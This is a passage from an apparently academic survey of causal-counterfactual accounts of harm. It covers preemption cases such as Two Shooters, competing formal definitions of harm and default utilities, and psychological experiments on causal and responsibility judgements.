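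Feit's theory had similar trouble with Poisoner and Shooter, where the gunman gets his chance only because the poison sends Norcross to the soda machine. The modified definition handles that case well. The shot kills Norcross before the poison can, so we can hold fixed that the poison didn't kill him, and the shot then counts as harming him by itself. The poisoning also harms him, because without it nobody would have shot him. But the henchman's bullet arrives at the same time as the leader's, so there is no such fact to hold fixed.

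The next table sets out these verdicts. Its last column keeps the definition of harm and changes only the definition of a cause.

| Case | Minimal plurality account | Beckers and colleagues | The same, with the 2005 definition of a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Shooters | The pair harms | The pair harms | Each shot harms |
| Deadly Mixture | Each injection harms | Each injection harms | Each injection harms |
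| Late Shooter | The pair harms | Only the first shot harms | Only the first shot harms |
| First bicycle theft | The theft and the rival's decision harm together | The theft harms | The theft harms |
| Poisoner and Shooter | Only the poisoning harms | Each act harms | Each act harms |
| Leader and henchman | Only the leader's shot harms | Only the leader's shot harms | Each shot harms |

The permissive definition fits intuition best in these six cases, but Fischer notes that critics consider it too permissive in others. Theorists haven't settled on a replacement. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls a universal definition elusive and reviews four prominent versions of the second condition alone. Beckers, one of the three people who wrote the definition of harm, has defended a different approach to causation. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026)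 summarises his approach as treating a cause as a necessary element of a set of events that suffices for the effect. By that summary, each shot in Two Shooters is a cause because either one suffices, which would change the harm definition's verdict on this case.

Fischer holds that there are three legitimate concepts of actual cause rather than a single correct one, and that people can learn something different from each about how to prevent an outcome.

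- A total cause passes the but-for test, so stopping it is enough.
- A path-changing cause passes only when we hold other facts at their actual values. Stopping it activates a backup, so one must stop the backup too.
- A contributing cause may pass only when we change other facts as well, and one must then stop several processes that are already under way.

Each concept includes the ones before it. Each cut brake is a total cause of the crash, the first bicycle theft is a path-changing cause of the loss, and each shot in Two Shooters is a contributing cause of the death.

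Fischer also objects to treating the two shots as a single compound cause, because that doesn't show whether one intervention is needed or several. This objection seems weak against Halpern's definition in Two Shooters, where the cause has two members, which suggests that both shots must be stopped. The bicycle case supports the objection better, because there the cause has only one member, yet preventing that theft would not have saved the bicycle.

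If Fischer is right, a theory of causation isn't enough to determine whether each shooter harms the victim. We would also have to decide which of the three concepts belongs in the definition of harm. Using total causes brings back CCA's verdicts on backup cases, while using contributing causes implies that each shooter harms the victim. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes making such choices by first asking what function the concept of an actual cause serves and then defining it accordingly.

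### Barney's pills

Beckers and colleagues look for a better contrast rather than use the simpler rule that an event is harmful whenever it causes an outcome below the default. They reject that rule because of a case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. Barney has a painful disease and can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. He takes only A because he believes that A alone will cure him completely and that both together will cure him only partly. In fact, A alone cures him partly, both together would have cured him completely, and nothing would have helped without A.

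Taking pill A plainly didn't harm Barney. But the simplest causal-counterfactual account implies that it did, because it caused him to be partly cured, and in the closest world where he isn't partly cured, he takes both pills and is completely well.

Beckers and colleagues give the outcome O a value of 2 for a complete cure, 1 for a partial one and 0 for none. Barney considers taking B only if he skips A, so B = not A. He takes A and is partially cured, so A = 1, B = 0 and O = 1. If we set A to 0, then O = 0, whether we let B change or hold it at 0. The only contrasting outcome is worse than the actual one, so taking A did no harm. Under the simpler definition, taking A would count as harm, because it caused an outcome of 1 when the default is presumably a complete cure.

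Their method starts from a change in the event and works forward to the outcome. The causal-counterfactual account starts from the absence of the outcome and uses the closest world without it, which may be one where the event still happened. Working forward also shows that, with a complete cure as the default, Barney's skipping pill B harmed him, because O would have been 2 if he had taken B as well.

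The contrast also matters when nobody could have reached the default. Beckers and colleagues mention a disease for which the best available surgery gives only temporary relief. A successful operation leaves the patient below the default of good health, but the operation does no harm because no alternative would have been better.

### Where the default comes from

Even when the causal theory identifies what caused a death, the choice of default can prevent that cause from counting as harmful. In Heart Attack, the heart attack counts as harmful only because the default is that Batman is alive. Someone might argue that a man with a cannonball coming at him can't expect to live, and set the default at 0. Batman's actual utility would then not be below the default, so the heart attack would do no harm even though it caused his death. The same argument would imply that the drone does no harm.

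Beckers and colleagues would presumably resist this, but they themselves sometimes let an existing danger lower the default. In a case from Shiffrin, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while saving her from drowning in a river. Suppose Veronica could have rescued her without breaking it. Beckers and colleagues say that Veronica harmed Betty if the default is a rescue without injury, but they also call it "quite defensible" to set the default at drowning, since survival is presumably all that matters to Betty in her situation. If the river can lower Betty's default, we need a reason why the cannonball can't lower Batman's. One possible reason is that Veronica was helping, but the definition doesn't refer to that. They offer no general rule for choosing defaults and regard the flexibility as an advantage.

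The default and the theory of causation both affect the expected harm of the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared, for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Richens and colleagues put the expected harm at 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second, while Beckers and colleagues put it at 0.16 and 0.2. Half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues don't count these deaths as harm, but Beckers and colleagues do, because the treatment killed the patients before the disease could, as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could.

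The first treatment kills nobody, but a fifth of the patients who receive it die of the disease. If the effects of the treatments are independent, the second treatment would have cured 80% of those patients, so the expected harm of the first is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This figure depends on comparing the treatments with each other as well as with doing nothing, and on taking a cure as the default. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. By their method, and again assuming independence, leaving everyone untreated would have an expected harm of 0.46, because 92% of the half who die would have been saved by at least one of the treatments.

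Halpern, who died in February 2026, was working on a rule for setting defaults. Lang (2026), in *Causality, Harm, and Elections*, describes a 2025 manuscript by Halpern and Spencer van Koevering that ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean what usually happens, what ought to happen or both. The default can then be the person's lowest utility in any of the most normal worlds. This gives the intuitive result for Batman, because heart attacks and flaming cannonballs are both abnormal, and he is alive in the most normal worlds.

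Lang objects that taking the worst of these worlds can set the default too low. His example is the 2000 American presidential election, in which Ralph Nader's candidacy may have prevented Al Gore from winning. If a Gore victory and a Bush victory were equally normal, the default for Gore's voters is their utility under Bush. They got that utility, so Nader's decision to run counts as doing them no harm, even if it took away their chance of a better result. The same problem arises for the drone's victims if massacres are common enough in their region that a world with one is among the most normal. Their default is then death, and the drone that killed them counts as doing them no harm. Reading "normal" as what ought to happen would avoid this, since nobody ought to massacre refugees, but whether the drone harmed them would then depend on a moral judgement as well as on what caused their deaths.

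## Why cases with the same causal structure get different verdicts

The drone's case may not be the only one where a verdict about harm depends on more than causes. Some pairs of cases, including one given by Richens and colleagues, share a causal model but seem to call for different verdicts.

### A thief and a marksman

In the first case, Bob is at a market with two dollars. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a better thief, is also following him, so Alice moves first and takes one dollar. Eve would have taken both, but she can't rob Bob after Alice has, because he will be calling the police. In the second case, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve but has a clear shot at Bob, and kills him painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first case but not in the second.

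Let E be 1 if Eve is there, A be 1 if Alice acts (by robbing or shooting Bob), and X be 1 if Eve robs or tortures him. In slightly simplified form, the equations for both cases are

A = E, and X = E and not A.

Bob's utility Y is 2 if neither woman acts, 1 if Alice does and 0 if only Eve does. In fact E = 1, A = 1 and X = 0, so Y = 1. The default is that Alice does nothing.

1. For the total harm, set A to 0. Then X = 1 and Y = 0, so the harm is max{0, 0 − 1} = 0.
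2. For the path-specific harm, block the arrow from Alice's act to Eve's. X stays at 0, so Y = 2 and the harm is 2 − 1 = 1.

Both calculations apply equally to the theft and the shot. To get the intuitive verdicts, Richens and colleagues use the path-specific harm for the thief and the total harm for the marksman. They use total harm for the marksman because Alice fires to prevent the torture, and the path-specific measure leaves out that effect. They acknowledge that anyone who chose either measure in advance would get one of the cases wrong. They also say that the shot still does direct harm, and that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer.

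The numbers 0, 1 and 2 only rank the outcomes, and more realistic numbers make the puzzle worse. If living is worth 100 to Bob, a painless death 0 and death by torture −50, the shot's direct harm is 100, while the theft's is the value of a dollar.

Choosing the measure by the agent's reasons also has odd results. Suppose the marksman hates Bob and knows nothing about Eve. Then we no longer have a reason to use the total harm, so the shot harms Bob, though he fares exactly as in the original case. Many people would accept that verdict, but it makes harm depend on the agent's reasons, which seem more relevant to blame. The rule also can't be applied to Batman's heart attack, because a heart attack isn't something done for reasons.

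The equations also leave out the fact that the thief could have warned Bob, whereas the marksman had no way to save him. If we let A = 2 stand for a warning that would have saved both dollars, and take the warning as the default, we get a total harm of 2 − 1 = 1 for the theft without blocking any path. A has no such value in the marksman's model. So the two cases share a causal structure only if we leave out some of what Alice could have done.

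### The car and the fence

The range of options also matters in an example from Beckers and colleagues. A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds unless it acts. The system could alert the driver, Bob, but its standard allows a driver ten seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely.

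Suppose the manufacturer has given the system only two options in such cases, to steer into the fence (F = 1) or do nothing (F = 0). Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car and K be 1 if Bob's car hits it. Then

F = C, and K = C and not F.

Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. This is the thief's model with the utilities halved.

The default is that Bob is unhurt, and his actual utility of 0.5 is below it. If we set F to 0 and hold K at its actual value of 0, Bob hits nothing and his utility is 1. By their definition, steering into the fence therefore harmed him. (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that there is harm in Many Threats, a case that Beckers and colleagues consider essentially the same.)

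Strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. To check this, we set F to 0 and hold nothing else fixed. Bob then hits the stationary car and his utility is 0, so steering into the fence was not a strict harm, though doing nothing would have been. The manufacturer can therefore admit that the system harmed Bob and argue that doing so was justified.

Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. We represent this claim by adding a third option, F = 2, for "alert the driver". If he is right, this option gives him a utility of 1 with nothing held fixed, and steering into the fence strictly harmed him. The crash and the injury are the same as before, and only the list of things the system might have done has changed.

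Beckers and colleagues claim only to show exactly what this dispute is about, not to settle it. Part of it is factual, since Bob may be wrong about what he could have done in eight seconds. The rest is about whether the model should include only the options the manufacturer programmed. If it should, manufacturers could avoid strict harm by giving their cars fewer options.

Strict harm is also very sensitive to small differences. The first bicycle thief strictly harms the owner if the second would have taken only the same bicycle. If the second would have taken the pump as well, the first theft is still a harm but not a strict one. Verdicts of strict harm can also depend on holding facts fixed, because the extra condition is met when the alternative would have been equally bad. Richens and colleagues are therefore not quite right to think that strict harm never depends on this, which is why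 they describe it as essentially their own measure with the least favourable default action and a threshold added.

### The officer on the riverbank

Richens and colleagues argue that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In their first counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer has a responsibility to save him if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

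The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the definition of Beckers and colleagues lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If the officer then attempts a rescue, the second sharpshooter doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. The default must be better than death, or the second sharpshooter wouldn't have harmed the soldier. So the definition implies that the officer also harmed the soldier, by not attempting a rescue that could not have worked.

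If the rescue is the default action, the total harm is 0, because the first sharpshooter would have fired. The direct harm is also 0, because calculating it holds the second sharpshooter's shot fixed. Blocking only the arrow from the rescue to the first sharpshooter would give a harm of 1, but Richens and colleagues say this isn't the harm we are interested in. That seems right, but it is another judgement about which paths matter.

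Beckers and colleagues reply, in the 2024 journal version of their paper, that this is a known problem for theories of causation and not specific to harm. In their simpler example, an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone, and one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of what the officer orders. The victim dies either way. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death by giving the order, but much less so to say that the officer caused it by not giving one. The definition treats both choices as causes. Beckers and colleagues mention that one could appeal to the moral difference between the two choices, and set the issue aside.

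*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2013) describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin had planned to poison the coffee but changed his mind. Let A be 1 if the assassin leaves out the poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and D be 1 if the person survives. Then D = A or B. Two Shooters has the same equation, with A and B as the shots and D as the death. Yet most people think that each shot helped to cause the death and that the antidote had nothing to do with the survival. Any definition of causation that uses only the equations must treat the two cases alike.

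Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of worlds by normality, like the one Halpern later used to set defaults. Their earlier paper, *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), describes a rule that lets us test for causation only in circumstances at least as normal as the actual ones. The first shot makes a difference if we suppose that the second shooter doesn't fire, which is more normal than what happened. For the antidote to make a difference, we have to suppose that the assassin poisons the coffee, which is less normal. The rule therefore counts the shot as a cause but not the antidote.

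The same rule doesn't obviously help with the other cases. The thief's act and the marksman's both make a difference if we suppose Eve leaves Bob alone, which is normal behaviour, so the ranking gives no reason to treat them differently. In the riverbank case, the officer had a duty to help, so if "normal" means what ought to happen, a rescue with nobody shooting is more normal than what happened, and the officer still counts as a cause. He avoids counting as one only if "normal" refers to what sharpshooters usually do. The moral difference that explains the spy case therefore supports the wrong verdict here.

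Some philosophers want to keep such rankings out of causation. *Essential Structure for Causal Models* proposes that a suitable model must meet a requirement called Evident Mediation. If this works, cases that seem to share a structure but differ in what caused what do not share a suitable model. The thief and marksman cases show the appeal of this approach, since their models also match only because they omit something. But they omit an option, and more detail about how the theft or the shot took effect would not supply it.

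### An ungiven golf club and a repaid theft

The second counterexample is about failing to help. Batman can give his golf clubs to Robin but has no obligation to. Eve plans to rob Robin and would not dare to if he were holding a club, but Batman doesn't know this. He keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin.

Eve harmed Robin only if the default is better than being robbed. But Robin would not have been robbed if Batman had given him the clubs, so Batman harmed him too. Richens and colleagues think Batman only failed to benefit Robin. They get this result by making "Batman keeps the clubs" the default action, so that keeping them does no harm.

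Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin. They say that causing someone to be robbed is different from causing them not to have golf clubs, and that "harm" is a morally neutral term, since forest fires harm people too. Saying that Batman harmed Robin therefore doesn't mean that Batman deserves blame. This reply is consistent, but it has the unwelcome implication that anyone nearby who could have lent Robin a golf club harmed him in the same sense, much as the Queen would have harmed Northcott by not watering his plants. To exclude these people, the modeller has to leave their choices out of the model.

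In the third counterexample, someone else reimburses the victim of a theft. Bob has one dollar. Alice hacks into his credit card and takes 50 dollars, and his colleague Eve gives him 50 out of pity. Bob ends up with one dollar, so if that is the default, Alice did him no harm. To count the theft as a harm of 50, Beckers and colleagues would need a default of at least 51 dollars. Richens and colleagues object that Bob has no reason to expect that much, and that the default would have to rise with the amount Alice stole. With path-specific harm, they can hold Eve's gift fixed, so the theft counts as a harm of 50.

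Beckers and colleagues reply that Bob gets his money back without noticing the theft. They think anyone who still insists that it harmed him is using "harm" to mean something close to blame. This is persuasive about Alice, at least if Bob was never short of money in between, but less so about Eve. *Quantifying Harm* counts an event as a benefit only if it leads to an outcome above a default that is never lower than the default for harm. Bob ends up with one dollar, which isn't above that default. On this account, then, Eve's gift didn't benefit him, even though he would have been 50 dollars poorer without it.

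### Who chooses the paths

The main objection in the other direction is that path-specific harm lets modellers tailor their results. Beckers and colleagues say that the choice of paths gives modellers significant extra freedom to do this. In the 2024 version they add that there is little point in having a default action if any action can be the default. They also note that Richens and colleagues set out to say whether an action caused harm, but answer only relative to a default and a set of paths.

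Richens and colleagues reply that these are inputs, like the control group in a drug trial, and that the default utility is an unexplained input too. The comparison explains why a measure of harm needs inputs. But researchers normally choose a control group before they know the results, whereas the argument for using different paths for the thief and the marksman starts from the verdicts we want.

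Richens and colleagues also argue that removing the choice makes things worse. They liken their rivals' search for facts to hold fixed to calculating the harm for every set of paths and keeping the largest figure. By that method, the officer on the riverbank counts as harming the soldier. The search is also impractical when a variable, such as a drug dose, can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use a simpler model with fewer variables. But their verdicts depend on which variables the model includes, so simplifying it can change who counts as having harmed whom.

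A systematic rule for choosing paths might answer the objection. *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023) proposes rules for tracing the process that leads from a cause to its effects. These rules depend on a prior distinction between default states of the world and departures from them, so even a systematic choice of paths may need information that isn't in the equations.

### What enters from outside the model

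Either team can get the intuitive verdicts on the thief and the marksman by adjusting something the equations don't determine. Most of the adjustments below are derived from the two definitions rather than proposed by either team.

| Input | Setting for the thief | Setting for the marksman | Measure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | Leave out the effect on Eve | Include the effect on Eve | Path-specific harm, then total harm |
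| Default action | Alice warns Bob | Alice holds fire | Total harm |
| Default utility | Bob keeps both dollars | Bob dies by torture | Harm by actual causation |
| Variables | Include whether Eve robs Bob | Leave out whether Eve tortures Bob | Harm by actual causation |
| Options | Rob, warn or do nothing | Shoot or do nothing | Strict harm |

Some of these inputs are more open to choice than others. According to Halpern and Hitchcock's 2011 paper, the choice of variables is partly subjective, but once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines the equations. They compare the modeller to a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes and has to justify that model to an opponent. Evidence can also settle whether the thief could have warned Bob, but no experiment can show which paths to block.

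The default utility is also ambiguous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which uses the definition of Beckers and colleagues to explain how a safety specification for an AI system could represent harm, describes the default as the "expected or 'normal' utility" in a situation. The expected and normal utilities can be very different. If the default is the expected utility, neither the thief nor the marksman harms Bob, because with Eve close behind him he can expect to lose both dollars in the first case and to die by torture in the second. If the default is his utility on a normal day, both harm him. The table gets the intuitive verdicts only by using one meaning for the thief and the other for the marksman.

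Philosophical accounts of harm rely on similar inputs. Norcross's salient alternative works like a default action that depends on the conversation. Hanna, like Richens and colleagues, uses intention, but for a different purpose. Hanna's rule removes the acts that express the agent's intention but still counts their effects on other people. If Alice had not tried to steal from Bob, Eve would have taken both dollars, so under this rule the theft is a benefit, as is the marksman's shot. Richens and colleagues can give the two cases different verdicts because they use Alice's reasons to decide whether her effect on Eve counts at all.

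Thieme relies on what the agent could have done, which seems to be the right thing to consider. But suppose Alice takes one of Bob's three dollars when Eve would have taken all three. On Thieme's account, Alice's theft can count as a benefit even though she could have warned Bob, just as a mere slap did.

### What kind of rule would settle it

A rule would have to fix these inputs without relying on a prior judgment about who harmed whom, and apply them in the same way to both cases in a pair. One candidate rule compares what the agent did with the best thing the agent could have done for the person, given how everyone else would have responded. On this rule, the thief harms Bob and the marksman does not. The officer does no harm, because nothing he could have done would have saved the soldier. Bob's complaint about the car depends on whether an alert would have worked.

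But the rule also makes every withheld gift a harm, including Batman's golf clubs when nobody plans to rob Robin. Beckers and colleagues compare that case with a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same options and utilities. They think the waiter is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about a shop assistant who withholds golf clubs that Bob has already paid for.

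Listing more options doesn't help here, because the only options in both cases are "give" and "don't give". One could hold that the cases are alike and that both refusals are harms, as the counterfactual comparative account implies. Anyone who wants different verdicts needs a rule about what people can expect or are entitled to. The rule need not be moral, since tipping customs are facts about how people behave. But customs can be unjust, and a rule based only on custom would imply that withholding wages does no harm where employers usually withhold them. A rule based on entitlement avoids this by making harm depend partly on what people owe each other.

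## How much weight intuitions about these cases can bear

Making harm depend on what people owe each other would worry philosophers who think that moral judgement already distorts people's sense of what is harmful. Their worry matters here because most arguments against CCA have the same form. A critic describes a case in which CCA implies that an act did no harm, readers feel sure that it did, and the critic concludes that CCA is false. The conclusion depends on that feeling, so if the feeling has a source unrelated to harm, a defender can discount it and keep CCA. Philosophers call an account of such a source a debunking explanation.

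### Wrong acts and harmful acts

Hanna tries to debunk an intuition about a case of omission. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Some people feel that the Joker harms Robin but Batman doesn't. Yet the Joker affects Robin only by changing Batman's mind, so the Joker and Batman each leave Robin without the same clubs. Hanna concludes that both harm Robin a little, and suggests that the contrary intuition comes at least partly from our tendency to call acts harmful more readily when we think they are wrong or ill-meant. Bradley, who rejects CCA, agrees that this tendency misleads people. A definition that required wrongdoing would exclude the harm done by earthquakes and by justified killing in self-defence.

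Hanna doesn't use this explanation against the preemption cases, but it might be extended to them because many involve wrongdoers. Two Shooters has two killers, the bicycle case has two thieves, and in Dark Knight a man chokes someone over a perceived slight. The parents in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, who give their child hay fever instead of a severe disease, are sadists. Readers condemn these people, and may be doing so when they say that the victims were harmed.

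Heart Attack has no villain, so moralising can't explain all of these intuitions, though it may strengthen the ones about attackers.

One way to test the cases with attackers is to change only the motive. Suppose the parents mean well and wrongly believe that either disease would make their child stronger. They could have left the embryo alone, but they choose hay fever and would otherwise have chosen the severe disease. It still seems that they harmed her, though nobody wished her ill. (They may have been careless, so this version removes the malice without removing every reason for blame.)

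Hanna suggests that, besides moralising, people may err because the worst kinds of harm come to mind first and distort their judgements about the rest. Similarly, people know that heart attacks are usually terrible for those who have them, and they may apply that knowledge to the Batman case even though the usual reason for thinking so is missing. De Villiers-Botha, a critic of CCA, puts the intuition in general terms when she writes that "heart attacks are harmful". A defender of CCA can agree with that and still deny that Batman's heart attack did overall harm.

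### De Villiers-Botha's reply to Hanna

De Villiers-Botha removes the villain from Dark Knight. In her version, the philosopher trips over a book that Knight has discarded and permanently damages her windpipe. If she hadn't tripped, a runaway lawnmower would have dismembered her. CCA implies that the fall benefited the philosopher, which De Villiers-Botha finds as implausible as the original verdict. Hanna's special rule for free acts doesn't apply, because tripping isn't a free act.

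The intuition seems weaker in this version, though. De Villiers-Botha grants that we might comfort the philosopher by telling her she was lucky to escape something worse. That is close to describing an overall benefit in CCA's sense, and few people would say it to someone Knight had just choked. But taking Knight out of the story removes both his malice and the option of his leaving her alone. A debunker will attribute the weaker intuition to the first change and Hanna will attribute it to the second, so comparing the two stories doesn't show who is right.

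De Villiers-Botha then turns the charge of moralising against Hanna, who holds that the choking harms the victim only if Knight is in control of himself. De Villiers-Botha thinks this confuses harmful acts with culpable ones, since the injury is the same either way and Knight's self-control affects only how much we should blame him.

Hanna reasonably answers that Knight's control matters because it means the victim could have escaped unhurt, which is a fact about her prospects and not about his guilt. But Hanna also agrees with Bradley that the quality of an agent's intentions doesn't affect how much harm the victim suffers, and this fits awkwardly with a rule that classifies acts by the agent's intentions. Under that rule, two attackers could inflict the same injury and avert the same worse one, yet do different amounts of harm because their basic intentions differed. Hanna can say that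 the rule uses intentions only to sort acts into types, without judging them morally, but that doesn't explain why the sorting should matter to the victim.

De Villiers-Botha's explanation is that people judge harm by whether an event affects someone's well-being in an appropriate way, and fill in whatever the story leaves out. Readers assume that Robin is doing well, so they think going without golf clubs hardly matters. If he instead had clinical depression, his psychiatrist had recommended golf, and he couldn't afford clubs, it would seem more plausible that Batman harms him by keeping them. Readers similarly assume that Batman had a good life before his heart attack. If he had been in agony and wanted to die, they might not think his death harmed him.

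These variations show that intuitions respond to welfare, but CCA can explain those intuitions too. The clubs would make more difference to a depressed Robin, and a man in permanent agony loses little by dying. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to change the backup while keeping the person's condition the same. When critics do this, their own responses are mixed, since Bradley grants that a doomed Batman has no reason to care which of the two kills him.

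### What happens to causal judgements when there is a backup

Psychologists have varied the backup and measured people's responses, but they asked about causation and responsibility, not harm. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, showed participants video clips of colliding billiard balls and asked how far one ball had caused another to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so. Some pairs of clips showed the same events but differed in what would have happened without the first ball. Participants' judgements differed greatly within these pairs, so they weren't judging only by the collision they had seen.

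A second experiment, with more than one candidate cause, showed that people also consider how a cause brought about the outcome. In a case of overdetermination, such as two rocks hitting a bottle at the same moment, neither rock affects whether the bottle shatters, but each affects how it shatters. In a model that includes both considerations, each throw can count as a cause and still get a lower rating than a throw that broke the bottle alone.

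Gerstenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment on overdetermination that Chang published in 2009. A toy train knocks down a house of cards after someone either pushes it or opens a gate that would have stopped it. In some versions, a second train is approaching from the other side and would have knocked the cards down anyway. Participants gave significantly higher causal ratings when the cards would have stayed up without the person's action. Whether the person had pushed the train or opened the gate made no difference.

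Shultz, however, concluded in 1982, from experiments with adults and children in different cultures, that people care more about a plausible mechanism than about dependence. Mandel also found in 2003 that people focused on events that were sufficient for an outcome in the circumstances when asked about its causes, but on events that were necessary for it when asked what would have had to be different to undo it. In Two Shooters each shot is sufficient and neither is necessary, so Mandel's results suggest that people will call each shot a cause while agreeing that stopping only one would not have saved the victim.

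Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, measured how much responsibility people assign when an outcome is overdetermined. They showed 40 online participants the results of a team game in which each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams needed every player to succeed, and others needed only one player in a group to succeed. Participants rated, on a slider from "not at all" to "very much", how responsible player A was for the team's result.

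In one set of four cases, the rules stayed the same and only the players' performances changed. The mean rating was 48 when two other players' results would have had to change before A's could make a difference, and 58 when only one would have. It was 82 and 90 in the two cases where A's result decided the outcome. Two Shooters resembles the case rated 58, since each shot would have decided the outcome if the other shooter had held fire.

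The ratings also depended on how much, before anyone played, the team needed A to succeed. In each of two losing teams, one other result would have had to change for A's to make a difference. A's mean rating was 25 in the team that had needed A's success less and 66 in the team that had needed it more. Participants sometimes gave a player who made no difference more responsibility than one who did. A simple but-for test correlated with the ratings at 0.74, while a model that combined how close a player came to making a difference with how important the player was beforehand correlated at 0.90.

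In these experiments, a backup lowered the ratings but left them well above zero. If people judged harm in the same way, neither side would be entirely right about their judgments. The counterfactual comparative account implies that neither shot does any harm, and many critics say that the second shooter is irrelevant to the harm the first one does.

The billiard experiments suggest another debunking explanation, which applies even to cases without a villain. Gerstenberg and colleagues hold that people are uncertain about what would have happened, and that this uncertainty affects their causal judgements. Philosophers who write these cases stipulate what would have happened, but readers may not fully accept it. Suppose Batman's remaining life is worth 100, and a reader half-consciously gives the cannonball a one in ten chance of missing. For that reader, the heart attack costs Batman an expected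 10, even if the reader judges harm exactly by CCA. This could explain a feeling that the heart attack did some harm, but not the feeling that the cannonball makes no difference at all.

### Why a cause or a culprit is not yet a harm

None of the participants in these experiments were asked whether anyone had suffered harm, and their judgements about causation or responsibility can't simply be treated as judgements about harm. Lagnado and colleagues discuss a real case that helps to show why. At the end of a five-hour siege in London, a barrister aimed a gun at the police, and three marksmen shot him dead. The post-mortem showed wounds to his brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him by itself. The inquest found that all three marksmen had fired lawfully.

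The post-mortem thus treated each wound as a cause of death, and the inquest didn't hold the marksmen legally responsible. Neither finding settles how much worse off any one shot left the barrister. That depends on what his life would otherwise have been like, and he was distressed and suicidal at the time. It also depends on whether we should imagine that the other two shots weren't fired either. A defender and a critic of CCA could accept all of these findings and still disagree about whether each shot harmed him.

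The formal measure behind the experiment has the same limit, since nothing in it measures welfare. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + N), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Each marksman scores 1/3, because the other two would have had to hold fire. The barrister scores 1 for aiming his gun, because in Lagnado and colleagues' simple model of the siege, nobody would have fired if he hadn't. In Two Shooters, each gunman scores 1/2. These scores would be the same whether the outcome was a death, a cure or a broken bottle.

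The score also doesn't measure blame, as Lagnado and colleagues point out, because it ignores intentions, knowledge and justification. A doctor whose patient dies of an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug caused the death but isn't to blame for it. Blame can also vary when the effect stays the same. In an earlier experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a figure, and in one version a team lost if anyone's estimate was off by more than two. Participants blamed players more for missing by four than for missing by three, though either miss was enough to lose the game. They seem to have judged how badly the person played as well as how the mistake affected the team. Similarly, someone who says that each gunman harmed the victim may be judging partly how bad the act was.

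*The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* treats when a person suffers harm as a question about well-being, and when one person harms another as a separate question about responsibility. Almost everyone agrees that the victim in Two Shooters suffers harm, and the dispute is about who or what harms the victim. Experiments on responsibility are therefore some evidence about how people think of the gunmen. They are much weaker evidence about how people think of Batman's heart attack, because nobody holds a heart attack responsible for anything.

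Researchers could test these intuitions directly by describing the same death with and without a backup cause, and with and without malice, and asking participants how much the event harmed the person who died. If moralising explains the intuitions, malice should raise the harm ratings even when the victim's losses are the same. If the critics of CCA are right about what people think, adding a backup should leave the ratings unchanged.

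### Wingårdh's objection from ordinary cases

Wingårdh argues that CCA fails in most ordinary cases of harm, so the objection doesn't need unusual examples. According to LSE's summary of the *Synthese* paper, it relies on the claim that there is usually no true answer about whether the victim would have been better off otherwise.

This could happen, for example, when possible worlds are equally close to ours. Suppose a driver knocks down a cyclist. If the driver had missed, the cyclist might have ridden home safely or might have been hit by a lorry at the next junction. If worlds of both kinds are equally close to ours, then on the standard rule neither "the cyclist would have been better off" nor "the cyclist would not have been better off" is true. CCA counts the collision as a harm only if the first claim is true, so it implies that the driver did not harm the cyclist.

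Peet and Pitcovski reach a related conclusion from physics. They argue that if physical processes are as chancy as the best theories suggest, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person extremely indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think CCA can avoid this only with a theory of counterfactuals that ignores atypical scenarios, and they present the choice between the two approaches as a dilemma.

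Wingårdh's objection still relies on the intuition that ordinary victims of harm really were harmed. But this intuition is much harder to debunk than the one about Batman. We can see that being knocked off a bicycle harmed the cyclist without disapproving of the driver or keeping track of a strange stipulation. If Wingårdh is right about the counterfactuals, critics no longer need preemption to refute CCA.

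They would still need it to choose a replacement. Some causal-counterfactual accounts handle preemption better than CCA does, but by Wingårdh's argument they would fail in ordinary cases for the same reason. Accounts that compare people with how they were before, or that define harm as a negative influence on well-being, don't directly depend on what would have happened otherwise, but they might depend on it indirectly if causation or influence does.

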